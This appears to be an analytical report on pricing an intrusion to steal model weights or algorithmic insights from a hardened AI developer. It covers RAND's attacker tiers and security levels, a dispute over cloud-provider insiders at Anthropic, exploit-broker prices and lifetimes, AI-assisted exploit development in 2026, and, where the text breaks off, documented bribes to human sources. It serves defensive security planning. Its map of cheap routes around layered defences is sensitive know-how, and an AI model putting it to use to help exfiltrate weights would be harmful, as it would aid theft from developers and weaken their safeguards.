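# Estimating the Cost of an Intrusion Against a Hardened AI Developer from Component Prices

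## What is being priced, and why

A component price estimate is a cost figure for a whole intrusion into an organisation's computers. An analyst lists what the intruders would need, prices each item and adds up the prices. The list usually includes exploits (working code that takes advantage of a software flaw), help from an insider, servers and equipment, and the labour of planning and running the operation. The total serves as a rough measure of security, on the reasoning that fewer attackers could or would pay for a more expensive attack.

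Some analysts now apply the method to developers of frontier AI, the companies whose models match or exceed the most capable of their time. A thief would most want the model weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Whoever copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that generating a thousand tokens, or about 750 words, with a finished model costs less than half a cent. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but RAND considers that harder to protect than the weights and thinks a thief might infer it from them. Stolen weights run without the developer's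 restrictions or monitoring. RAND judged that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly by 2024, citing cases involving Meta and the French developer Mistral.

Security teams want a price so they can compare defences. Other things equal, a measure that adds a million dollars to the attacker's bill is worth more than one that adds a thousand. Developers promise in published policies to provide stronger security for more capable models, and they often describe that security by naming the attackers it should stop, so a regulator checking the promise needs some idea of what those attackers can afford. An insurer who covers theft has to guess how many attackers would find the job worth paying for. Analysts of competition between states compare the figure with the cost of training a rival model.

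The cost of an intrusion can mean its full cost or its marginal cost. The full cost is what the operation costs an attacker who starts with nothing and must buy or build every part. The marginal cost is what one more operation costs an attacker who already has the tools, staff and access. Suppose an exploit costs $2 million to develop and stays secret long enough for ten operations. The full cost of any of them includes the whole $2 million, while the marginal cost of the tenth includes only the risk that using the exploit again will expose it. The difference matters most for states, because RAND warns that their marginal cost is much lower than the full cost. Readers can safely compare a figure with an attacker's budget only if the analyst states which cost it represents.

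### What RAND did in 2024

RAND sorts attacking operations into five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to their people, time, money and existing infrastructure. The lowest tier covers an amateur with several days and up to $1,000, and the highest covers a state operation with a thousand specialists, years of work and up to $1 billion.

RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, describe defences, and each level should stop the tier of attackers with the same number. An SL3 system can probably thwart criminal syndicates and insiders, and an SL4 system can probably thwart most standard operations by leading intelligence services. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously, as a level at which a developer could plausibly argue that the system would stop most of the highest-priority attacks by the most capable states.

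RAND interviewed 32 experts for the study (its concluding chapter counts 31). They were six national-security officials who specialise in information security, six prominent security specialists from industry, fourteen people in senior posts at frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), four independent AI experts with experience at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. From these interviews and published sources, the team compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. They range from unpatched flaws, through stolen passwords, bribery and tampering with suppliers, to soldiers seizing a building. RAND included a vector only if it found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that remain secret.

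The RAND study includes some prices, mostly in its appendix of examples. It gives a range of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single zero-day (a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about). A cable with a hidden remote-control chip costs $180, a subscription to a criminal phishing service $400 a month, and laboratory equipment that can pick up decryption keys from electrical emissions $3,000. These figures illustrate how accessible an attack is. They come from different years and different kinds of seller, and RAND never adds them up into a total for an operation. Anyone who cites the study for "the cost of stealing a model" is probably using one of the tier budgets, such as the $10 million in the definition of OC4. RAND chose that number as a ceiling to describe a class of attacker, and it does not depend on what the theft would cost.

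The most quantitative part of the study is a table of feasibility scores, which rate how likely a single operation is to succeed for every vector and tier. Scores run from 1, a chance of up to 20 percent, to 5, a chance of more than 80 percent, in steps of 20 percentage points. Bribery and other willing cooperation by staff, for instance, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. RAND collected estimates from the experts, showed them the tentative results, and then brought them together in workshops where they debated the scores. Because most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, RAND describes the published scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion, not as mathematical averages. The team set aside experts' claims that something was infeasible when hard evidence contradicted them.

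Experts agreed about what the weaker tiers of attacker can do but disagreed about OC4 and OC5. They also agreed fairly well about ordinary digital attacks, but their answers varied widely on human sources, physical entry, supply chains and unusual technical surveillance. This complicates pricing an attack on a well-defended company, because the experts' answers varied more for the attackers and methods that matter most once the easy ways in are closed.

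Under RAND's definitions, an analyst cannot treat the scores as odds and divide the price of a step by its chance of success to get an expected cost. The scores assume an average technology company at SL1, with security tools that anyone can buy. Where a vector consists of defeating one particular defence, the experts assumed that defence was present. So the 4 for bribery at OC4 means a 60 to 80 percent chance against an average company, and it provides no figure for a developer at SL3 or SL4. RAND also counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even with further steps to go. Each score already reflects whether the attacker would be willing to proceed given the costs and risks, so combining it with a price would count the cost twice. The OC3 tier covers gangs, terrorists and disgruntled employees, and RAND entered for each vector the score of whichever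 actor is best at it, so no single attacker has all the abilities in that column.

RAND used the scores to sort defences into levels, placing a measure at the lowest level whose matching tier scored above 1 on the attack in question. Eight of the vectors score 1 for every tier up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that worries only about criminals could reasonably ignore them. For a cost estimate, the list of vectors is more useful than the scores, because an analyst can check it for cheap attacks missing from the estimate.

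### Choices that come before any price

The analyst has to decide what the attacker is after before looking up prices. RAND's 2024 study concerns weights. These run to terabytes, and most people who use a model never need to read them directly, both of which help a defender. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the study's framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper. These insights can be worth a great deal. Among language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Unlike weights, some of the most important insights are short enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

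Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their analysis on a May 2025 workshop in San Francisco with twenty experts, ten of whom took part remotely in their own time. They identified 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six of the vectors are new, and most of those involve watching, listening or talking, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing an employee into conversation, or approaching a former employee. The experts also judged several vectors feasible even for OC1 attackers, including carelessly exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees. A cost estimate that starts with a chain of rare exploits may therefore be right for a company's weights but far too high for its insights, whose cheapest leak might cost as little as a dinner. The team expects some developers to protect the two unequally on purpose, for example with the weights at level 4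 and the insights at level 2.

The thief's later expenses also differ. Someone with a stolen weight file can run the model at once, while someone with a stolen training recipe still needs computing power, data and engineers. Some insights keep their value for only weeks, and a competitor may publish the same idea before the thief can use it. An estimate that stops at the moment of theft therefore understates the cost of exploiting stolen ideas.

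The analyst also has to define success, because the definition determines where a route ends. A route is one complete sequence of steps that gives the attacker what it wanted. The obvious standard is a complete copy of the weights at full precision, but an attacker may settle for less. RAND advises defenders to assume that a thief would take a compressed copy, with only four bits for each weight, because such copies perform decently. In models that divide their work among specialised parts, a quarter of the weights might be enough to give dangerous capabilities. RAND's scope also includes mimicry, in which someone trains an imitation on the model's answers without touching the original file. The definition should also cover whether the theft has to stay secret. Most of RAND's analysis of states assumes that the thief wants to avoid detection. An attacker who does not mind discovery has cheaper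 and cruder options, though it may face retaliation afterwards.

An estimate must also define the attacker's starting position carefully. RAND's definitions give an OC2 attacker some personal tools and no access to the target, and an OC4 attacker vast infrastructure, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. An OC3 insider has little money or technical skill but may have worked near the weights for years. One list of component prices cannot cover all of them, because the insider doesn't need most of the items and an intelligence service already has many of them. Geography can also be part of the starting position. RAND notes that a developer will have a much harder time if it is based in a country whose own intelligence services are ready to use state power against companies there.

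### Whose staff are inside the perimeter

Large developers run their models partly on other companies' computers, so the analyst has to decide whether a break-in at one of those companies counts. The question caused a public dispute in November 2025, when Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in a post there that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was probably in breach of its own security policy.

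The disputed policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), ties the company's safeguards to the capabilities of its models. For models at its third safety level, ASL-3, Anthropic committed to being "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the weights. The attackers it listed included organised criminals, terrorist organisations, internal employees and corporate espionage teams. It excluded state programmes that target the company specifically and "sophisticated insiders", whom it defined by their access to systems that process the weights. According to Anthropic's list of policy changes, the exclusion of sophisticated insiders was new, because until May 14, 2025 the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

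Habryka's case has four steps. Anthropic promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft might have such teams. Many of these companies' cloud regions offer Claude, so copies of the weights must sit in many ordinary data centres. If a senior executive gave the order, a team at one of the three could get nearly unlimited physical access to the machines. A competent team with that access could extract the weights. For the last step, he relied on an Anthropic paper about what data centres would need to protect models against physical tampering. He said most of those measures are not yet standard practice.

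Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, wrote that the company extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including cloud environments, and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, replied that the May change had put the scenario outside the policy. He doubted that the cloud companies have teams whose job is to steal from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft at least until AI is far more capable than it is today. His concern at this capability level was individuals and small groups of terrorists. He said he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

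Much of the exchange was about what "insider" meant. Habryka took it to mean people who work for Anthropic, and had expected 50 to 100 of them to count as sophisticated. He put the number at 2,000 to 3,000 under the broader definition he understood Karnofsky to be using. Karnofsky rejected that count. He meant people with authorised access to the weights, and did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had it. He conceded that he did not know why the policy referred to access to "systems that process model weights".

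Another participant disputed the technical premise. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee can reach customers' data, whatever their privileges, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Someone replied in the thread that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of defeating such protections. Neither side could settle the point in public because developers keep the necessary details secret.

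For a price estimate, how much the two readings of the policy change the total matters far more than which one is correct. Going from 50 to 100 people to 2,000 to 3,000 multiplies the number of potential human sources by 20 to 60, which gives an attacker a better chance of finding a cheap one. If the attacker is the cloud company itself, the usual components almost vanish because it already owns the building, leaving the risk of getting caught. Max Hodak, who argued with Habryka on Twitter, held that the theft would be a felony, that executives would go to prison, and that Microsoft would lose more in market value than it could gain. Habryka agreed that an attempt was unlikely. He guessed at a 50 percent chance that one of the three companies had a capable team and a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. A list of component prices omits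 prison and a fall in the share price, which are nearly the whole cost in this case.

RAND's benchmarks, the measures it considers the minimum for each security level, cover a developer's suppliers as well as the developer itself. At SL2, an ordinary cloud data centre satisfies the requirement for physical security. At SL3, no third-party service may have access to the weights, and any supplier whose staff or code could reach sensitive material must match the developer's own security. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet the requirements of SL4, though a more specialised one might. An analyst who ignores the cloud provider when pricing an attack on an "SL4 developer" is therefore not using RAND's definition of SL4.

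### What "hardened" does to the sum

A hardened developer has built its defences to stop skilled, well-funded attackers as well as opportunists. In a component estimate, hardening adds steps that the attacker has to pay for. RAND expresses this most clearly through the independent security layer, which the security team believes would hold even if every other layer had failed completely. RAND's benchmarks require two such layers for SL3, four for SL4 and eight for SL5. Testers attack each layer separately, and if any of them fails, the whole system fails the review. RAND raises the number of layers because more capable attackers have more zero-days. Two layers protect against an attacker who occasionally has a zero-day, but the top states can produce new ones quickly.

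RAND's tier budgets grow much faster than the number of layers, which doubles from SL3 to SL4 and again at SL5. The budgets come to $500,000 per layer at OC3, $2.5 million at OC4 and $125 million at OC5. Adding layers of the same quality would therefore not keep up, and each layer has to become much harder to get through. The layers also have to be independent. If two rely on the same operating system or the same administrator, one exploit or one bribe may open both, and an analyst who prices them separately has overstated the cost.

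Other measures raise the cost by making the operation take longer. At SL3, staff who work with the weights do so only through interfaces that make copying difficult. Under one of the options RAND describes, each approved researcher can take out one gigabyte of data a month, and no more than about fifty accounts have such an allowance. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take 1,000 months, or about 83 years, through one account and 20 months through all fifty. RAND also tells defenders to assume that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file, since a partial or compressed copy can still be valuable. Fifty accounts would then need two months. The limit therefore enters the estimate as years of operator time or as the number of people the attacker must recruit or impersonate, and both depend heavily on the definition of success. At SL4, hardware enforces the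 limit on every connection, with an example ceiling of 5 percent of the weights' size per year.

This applies only to an attacker who goes through the layers of defense around the main copy of the weights. RAND stresses that strength against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, and gives the example of a company with otherwise comprehensive security that has left a less protected copy of the weights somewhere. An attacker who finds that copy doesn't have to pay to get through the layers around the main one. The layers therefore determine the cost only of routes that pass through them, and the cost of the theft is that of the cheapest open route.

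Leading developers' public statements do not map neatly onto RAND's scale, which makes it hard to tell which level they have reached. Anthropic's ASL-3 list of attackers, which includes criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, looks close to SL3. But SL3 also includes a senior member of the research team who turns against the company, and Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders would leave that person out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, puts the safety levels in an appendix of notes, while its main chapters cover a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues guessed that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures of the lower levels for insights, and wrote that companies could probably begin on level 3 now. RAND judged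 in 2024 that SL5, the top of its scale, was not yet possible for anyone and would probably require help from national security agencies.

In a cost estimate, "hardened" is usually an assumption about the target's security. It is more careful to price the same theft separately for a developer at SL3 and one at SL4, and to state the security level with each figure.

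## Pricing exploits

Published prices for exploits range from about $10,000 to $20 million. After choosing a route, an analyst must pick a price from that range for each exploit it requires, and a careless choice can change the total a hundredfold. Much of the spread exists because the prices are for different goods, or for the same goods at different stages of a sale.

In *What Is a Bug Worth?*, Ellis (2026) separates four goods that buyers and journalists tend to lump together. A defect is a flaw, and most never become weapons. A primitive is a proven way to get something useful out of a defect, and people who assemble chains buy primitives as parts. A chain is a complete way into a target. Access is what the final customer wants, such as the contents of an inbox. According to a US indictment of March 2025, the Chinese hacking contractor i-Soon charged $10,000 to $75,000 for each email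 account it broke into. That price covers the contractor's staff and servers, so an analyst who entered it as the price of an exploit and then added operator time would count the labour twice.

A broker's published list shows what the broker will pay a researcher for an exploit. An attacker who buys it from the broker may pay more or less than that. Two former middlemen whom Ellis cites took commissions of 15 to 17 percent, so their customers paid more than the researchers received. But a broker who sells one exploit to several customers can charge each of them less than the broker paid the researcher.

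### How good the evidence is

*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of about 150 prices since 2007, ranks its evidence in eight tiers. From highest to lowest, they are sales proved in court, leaked contracts, official statements by a buyer or seller, journalism with named sources, single-outlet reports based on anonymous sources, brokers' public offers, listings on criminal forums, and general market estimates. An offer price is what a buyer advertises it will pay, while a confirmed price is what a court record, leaked contract or official statement shows somebody paid.

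The table gives an example for most tiers. The broker's offer comes from TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, which surveyed public price lists as of early 2026. The forum listing comes from Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026). The other examples are in the compilation.

| Kind of evidence | Example | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court record | Eight stolen exploits, sold to the Russian broker Operation Zero | $1.3 million in all | Up to 2025 |
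| Leaked contract | Windows exploit, exclusive sale to the spyware company Hacking Team | $95,000 | 2014 |
| Government disclosure | Mexico's 31 contracts for Pegasus spyware | $61 million in all | 2011–2018 |
| Named-source journalism | FBI purchase of a way past an iPhone's passcode | $900,000 | 2016 |
| Broker's offer | Crowdfense, iPhone chain that needs no action by the victim | $5–7 million | 2024 |
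| Forum listing | Microsoft Exchange mail server exploit | $200,000 asked | May 2026 |
| Market estimate | *Forbes* range for an iPhone exploit | $100,000–250,000 | 2012 |

A well-documented price can still be for the wrong thing. Mexico paid $61 million for a spyware service whose exploits are not priced separately. The FBI paid $900,000 for a way into a phone that agents already had in their possession. *The Washington Post* reported that sum in 2021, five years after the payment. The compilation lists it among court-proved and official figures, although it belongs one tier lower under the compilation's own ranking.

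Even a confirmed price shows only what one buyer was willing to pay. In 2007, the security researcher Charlie Miller described selling a Linux flaw to a US government agency for $50,000. A different agency had offered $10,000 for the same flaw, and he had also been offered $80,000 on the condition that the exploit worked against a particular version of Linux.

Forum listings are even weaker evidence. The Russian security company Kaspersky found 547 advertisements to buy or sell exploits between January 2023 and September 2024, according to EngineerIT's *Half of dark web exploit listings target zero-day vulnerabilities*. Exploits for remote code execution, which let an attacker run code on another machine over a network, averaged $100,000. Kaspersky warned that scams were rife and that it was hard to confirm that the exploits worked.

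BI.ZONE, another Russian security company, found that 77 percent of the flaws offered in listings from January to October 2026 had never been publicly described, according to CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026). These flaws could be real and still secret, or some of them may not exist. Antipov's *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (2026) reports that some deals closed in less than six hours, but that BI.ZONE offered no independent confirmation of the sellers' claims.

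The listings that Positive Technologies collected in May 2026 give some reason for suspicion. The seller of the $200,000 Exchange exploit cited flaws that Microsoft had patched in 2021. Another seller wanted $105,000 for an exploit against WordPress, the website software, while Crowdfense was offering $500,000 for one. An Outlook exploit was listed at $100,000, and Crowdfense was offering $300,000. A seller with a working WordPress exploit would give up nearly $400,000 by selling it on a forum instead. Some sellers may be unable to deal with a broker, or may plan to sell the same exploit many times, but the gap could also exist because many of the exploits are fake. At the low end, Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 1-day with mass shell access* (2026) records an asking price of $11,000 for a flaw in an unnamed product.

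### From offer to sale

In 2023, SecurityWeek reported that Operation Zero was advertising up to $20 million for exploit chains that take over iPhones or Android phones, and that it said the end user was a country outside NATO. Its head, Sergey Zelenyuk, said the bounties might be temporary and reflected market conditions at the time, according to Cyber Security News. A commentator in CPO Magazine called the $20 million figure "irrationally high". In 2024, Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, offered up to $7 million for an iPhone chain, $5 million for an Android chain and $9 million for a chain delivered by text message, according to SecurityWeek.

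An advertisement of this kind attracts sellers and press coverage, and it costs a broker very little because the broker pays nothing until somebody delivers an exploit that meets its conditions. In an announcement quoted by Security Affairs, Crowdfense gave a range of $10,000 to $9 million and promised to price partial chains case by case.

The Williams case provides a confirmed price paid by the Russian broker Operation Zero. Peter Williams was the general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools. He stole eight exploits from the company and sold them to Operation Zero for about $1.3 million, an average of about $162,500 each. A US court sentenced him to 87 months in prison, and the US government imposed sanctions on Operation Zero in February 2026, as ForkLog reported.

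Ellis and the compilation both compare the $162,500 with the $20 million offer to show how far sale prices fall below advertised ones. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the $20 million was for a complete chain against a phone, while the $162,500 is an average over eight exploits that may not have been complete chains or aimed at phones. The compilation also cites the case to support a rule that brokers pay 30 to 70 percent of their advertised ceilings. But $162,500 is less than 1 percent of $20 million, so either the rule is wrong or the two figures describe different goods. In either case, an analyst should not use the rule to estimate a sale price from an advertised offer.

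Stolen exploits may also sell for less than the going rate. A thief cannot promise the buyer exclusivity, because the company that built the exploits still has them. He may be unable to keep them working, he takes a risk every time he approaches another buyer, and he cannot go to court to collect a debt. Since he spent nothing on development, he can also accept a low price and still profit. Williams received less than the $2 million promised in a contract he signed in December 2023. Part of the gap may come from how brokers pay. Maor Shwartz, a former broker, described a system with no advance, a first payment once the buyer had validated the exploit, and the rest over three to six months.

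Internal files leaked from the Italian company Hacking Team in 2015 give a better picture of ordinary negotiated prices. They show that the company paid the Russian researcher Vitaliy Toropov $45,000 in 2013 for an exploit against Adobe Flash Player, and $40,000 and $39,000 for two more by 2015. These sales were not exclusive, so Toropov could sell the same exploits to others. Hacking Team paid for the first in monthly instalments of 50, 25 and 25 percent. Instalments give the seller a reason to keep the flaw secret, and they can save the buyer money if the software's maker fixes the flaw early.

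Hacking Team paid more for exclusive rights and haggled over the price. The broker Netragard listed an Adobe Reader exploit at $100,000 and accepted $80,500, a discount of about 20 percent. Another broker lowered its price by about 37 percent, from $150,000 to $95,000, for an exploit that turns limited access to a Windows machine into full control.

These sales also show that offers do not always exceed confirmed prices. In November 2015 Zerodium, the first broker to publish a full price list, was offering $80,000 for an Adobe Reader exploit and $50,000 for one that gives full control of an operating system. Hacking Team had paid about the same for the Reader exploit and nearly twice as much for the operating system exploit. One likely reason is that Hacking Team was buying from brokers at resale prices, while Zerodium's list gave the prices it offered researchers.

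Most exploits should therefore be priced as a range. If a confirmed price exists for the same kind of product, the range should include it alongside current offers, with the date and type of evidence for each. If none exists, the analyst should mark the range as based only on offers. The $20 million figure should be used only if the attack route goes through a phone, and even then as an extreme.

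### Prices for phones and prices for servers

The highest published prices are for phone and browser exploits, because governments and spyware companies want to watch people. A developer's weights sit on servers, behind firewalls, cloud software and accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI models). Brokers list prices for only some of these targets, and they offer much less for them.

| Target | Crowdfense offer | Other figures |
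|---|---|---|
| iPhone, no action by the victim | $5–7 million | Apple's own top award: $2 million |
| Chrome on a desktop computer, full chain | $1.5 million | Zerodium's last list: $500,000 |
| Web server software (Apache, Microsoft IIS) | $500,000 | Zerodium's last list: $200,000–500,000 |
| Escape from a virtual machine | $500,000 | Pwn2Own contest prizes, 2024: $150,000–250,000 |
| Microsoft Exchange or SharePoint | $250,000 | Forum asking price for Exchange, 2026: $200,000 |
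| Full control of a Windows or Linux machine from limited access | $100,000 | Hacking Team purchase for Windows, 2014: $95,000 |
| Fortinet firewall | $100,000 | Operation Zero offer: up to $200,000 |

Most of these figures come from TrendAI, whose Zero Day Initiative buys flaws to get them fixed and runs the Pwn2Own hacking contests. Apple also pays for flaws to get them fixed, and it doubled its top award from $1 million to $2 million. Operation Zero's firewall offer appears in Paganini's *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits*. The compilation also includes a forum listing for a Fortinet exploit at $30,000, so the published figures for one brand of firewall differ by a factor of nearly seven, and none of them is a confirmed sale. Operation Zero offered twice as much as Crowdfense for firewall exploits but less than a third as much for Microsoft Word exploits.

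In 2024, RAND put the price of a single zero-day at $10,000 to $2.5 million, based on one broker's price list. The upper end matches what Zerodium offered in 2019 for an exploit chain against Android phones, a record at the time according to CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019). This 250-fold range describes the market fairly, but it does not help much in pricing an exploit against a particular server.

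RAND's SL4 calls for four independent layers. If an attacker needed one exploit for each, the four would cost $400,000 to $2 million at $100,000 to $500,000 apiece, which is typical of the server products in the table. They would cost $28 million at Crowdfense's top iPhone price, and $40,000 to $10 million at RAND's range. These rough figures are not estimates for a real SL4 developer, since a well-built layer may have no exploit on sale at any price.

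Old prices are also hard to update because prices for different targets have changed at different rates. *Forbes* put an iPhone exploit at $100,000 to $250,000 in 2012. Zerodium offered $500,000 in 2015 and $1.5 million in 2016, and Crowdfense offered up to $7 million in 2024. Over roughly the same period, the price of full control of a Windows machine hardly changed, from the $95,000 that Hacking Team paid in 2014 to Crowdfense's $100,000. An analyst who adjusted an old server price by the rise in phone prices would overstate the current server price many times over.

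An exploit can draw low offers even if it is hard to make. TrendAI argues that exploits for firewalls and similar devices are underpriced for the access they provide. As evidence, it compares brokers' offers with its own contest prizes. The offers are 20 to 40 times the prizes for phone exploits but only two to five times for home router exploits. Demand probably explains much of this difference, because a spyware company can spread the cost of a phone chain over many customers, while few buyers have a similar use for a router exploit.

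For the same reason, prices are scarce for the most specialised parts of a developer's defences. Crowdfense lists several remote-access and network products without prices, and TrendAI's tables omit accelerators, the software that manages large clusters of them, and cloud companies' internal systems. An attacker would probably have to commission or develop an exploit for such a system, so its cost would be mostly specialists' salaries for an unknown number of months. Estimating that labour is better than assuming the exploit would cost as much as one for a phone just because both targets are "hard".

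Attackers can also get in without an exploit. Ellis notes that stolen credentials were the starting point in 16 percent of the intrusions that the security company Mandiant investigated for its 2025 report, compared with 33 percent for exploits. An attacker who can get the same access with a password does not need to pay $500,000 for an exploit, so an exploit's price is an upper limit on the cost of a step wherever a substitute exists. The exploit price matters more at a hardened developer than at an ordinary company, because a hardened developer will have closed many of the cheaper ways in.

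### How long an exploit lasts

A buyer cannot know how long an exploit will keep working. The software's maker may remove the flaw in a routine update without noticing it. Someone else may find and report it, or a victim may detect an attack and expose it.

The best-known data come from a 2017 RAND study of zero-days. According to Ellis's summary, it put their typical life at about 6.9 years and the chance that outsiders would find a given one at 5.7 percent a year. Ellis thinks these figures almost certainly overstate how long an exploit lasts in 2026. Even at the old rate, if a route depends on three exploits with independent risks, the chance of losing at least one is about 16 percent in a year. It rises to about 25 percent over 20 months, the time RAND's example gives for copying a one-terabyte model through fifty limited accounts. Chance fixes and detection would raise these chances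 further.

Price lists leave out upkeep. Each time the maker updates the software, somebody has to check that the exploit still works and often has to repair it. Ellis considers upkeep the most underestimated cost in the market and says that, for the hardest targets, it exceeds the combined cost of discovery and development within 12 to 18 months. His example is a $7 million chain that needs $200,000 of maintenance a month. At that rate, upkeep comes to $3.6 million after 18 months and matches the purchase price only after 35 months. The purchase price includes the seller's profit, so the example does not refute the claim, but it suggests that the claim holds only for some chains. Either way, upkeep raises the cost of a slow theft above the initial price of the exploits.

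Detection can destroy an exploit's value at once. Ellis argues that the attacker loses more than the purchase price, because a discovered exploit also exposes the attacker's methods and may reveal their identity. The size of the loss depends on the attacker and the exploit. TrendAI describes firewall exploits as "affordable enough to burn". Ellis, drawing on research for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reports that elite Chinese teams use an exploit first and then pass it down to less skilled teams, often after detection. Detection therefore destroys less of an exploit's value for attackers who work this way than it would for a Western agency.

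The estimate therefore has to include the length of the operation as well as the price of the exploit. If a $500,000 exploit works for five years, a year of access costs $100,000. If it works for only six months, a year of access takes two such exploits and costs $1 million. This difference matters to an attacker who has to copy weights slowly through a rate limit, but not to one who needs only an afternoon inside.

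### What AI changed in 2026

The cost of finding flaws fell sharply during 2026. In *The falling cost of a hack*, Xint, which sells AI security testing, describes having seven publicly available models look for one critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The flaw was real and absent from the models' training data. In the earliest test, the best model ran for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding it. Models still could not find it in May. One found it for $43 in July, and in September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24, a tenfold drop in cost in about two months.

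The $4.24 is the cost of a successful search for a flaw that Xint already knew was there. An attacker also pays for the searches that find nothing. If only one $4.24 run in a hundred turned up a useful flaw, each flaw would cost $424. That is still far less than any broker's offer, but turning a flaw into a working exploit chain takes much more work. Xint describes AI laboratories as spending tens of thousands of dollars to build exploit chains, which is a more useful figure than $4.24 for pricing an attack on a hardened developer.

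Anyday Security's *"No Public PoC" Is Dead* (2026) describes how the firm gave an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the maker's advisory and patch for hundreds of flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and Linux. The model produced at least a reproducible crash for more than 200 of them, at a median cost of $25.42. Of the working exploits it built, 80 percent were for flaws with no public exploit. A crash is much less than a reliable exploit, though, and makers had already fixed all these flaws, so they help an attacker only against a target that hasn't installed the patch.

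In October the security company XBOW used a public OpenAI model to build a Chrome exploit chain from three flaws in six days, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026). The chain allowed the team to run code on Windows, and Google has since fixed all three flaws. The headline put its value at $250,000, a sixth of what Crowdfense offers for a desktop Chrome chain. Development may have cost less than either figure. Five specialists working all six days at $3,000 a day each would have cost $90,000, excluding any failed projects.

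Attackers seem to have gained most from flaws that were already public. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined disclosures and attacks from January to August. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 to 10,740, and attackers exploited 141 distinct flaws, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the flaws AI discovered led to remote code execution. Google's researchers attributed the rise in attacks to attackers quickly weaponising high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days", and thought attackers might be using AI to reverse-engineer patches.

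One of Google's examples shows how short the interval between disclosure and exploitation has become. An AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust software that companies use to manage remote access. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more joined in within a week. A company that installs such a patch on the first day is protected before most attackers have an exploit, while one that takes two weeks is exposed to people who spent almost nothing. The description of the target should therefore include its patching speed, which determines whether the attacker needs a zero-day.

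People in the market disagree about whether cheap flaws will mean cheap, reliable exploits. Xint thinks an ordinary attacker needs noticeably less money and skill every few months. In April 2026, Ellis accepted this for easy targets but expected the hardest ones to become more expensive and experts who use AI to pull further ahead of everyone else. He pointed to a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which elite human teams built the three best automated systems. XBOW's chain partly supports both views, because the model was publicly available but professionals directed it. The claim that hard targets would become more expensive looks shakier now that six days have been enough for a browser as well defended as Chrome.

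d'Antoine (2026), in *Introducing the Half-Day*, takes a position between them. She works at Margin Research, a security firm, and uses the term "half-day" for a zero-day in software that AI models are already searching heavily. Such a flaw still has value, but the buyer has to assume that it will not last and that a rival may hold the same one. She expects supply to swing quickly between glut and shortage. On this view the price of an exploit could fall while the cost of staying inside a target rises. If the price halved and the working life shrank to a tenth, each month of access would cost five times as much.

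Published prices had not visibly fallen by the spring of 2026. Crowdfense's 2024 offers were still current when TrendAI surveyed them early that year. The server and email exploits on forums that May had asking prices of $80,000 to $200,000, close to the $100,000 average that Kaspersky had found in 2023 and 2024. All of these prices predate the fall in costs that Xint measured between May and September, so they cannot settle the argument. Until newer sales come to light, an analyst can price an exploit against common software at tens of thousands of dollars for an attacker whose specialists can build it using AI, and at the broker's price for an attacker who has to buy it. Neither figure has much evidence behind it for accelerators and other rare systems.

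## Pricing human sources

Human sources, the people with access who help an attacker, have no published price lists like those of exploit brokers, so their prices come mostly from criminal cases. An analyst can also estimate how much money would compensate an employee for risking a job, savings and freedom. Some sources need no bribe because the attacker deceives or threatens them, or planted them in the company.

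### Documented payments and offers

| Year | Role | Access or material given | Sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–2001 | Robert Hanssen, FBI agent | Counterintelligence secrets | About $1.4 million in cash, diamonds and bank deposits | Life in prison |
| 1985–1994 | Aldrich Ames, CIA officer | Identities of US agents in the Soviet Union | About $2.5 million | Life in prison |
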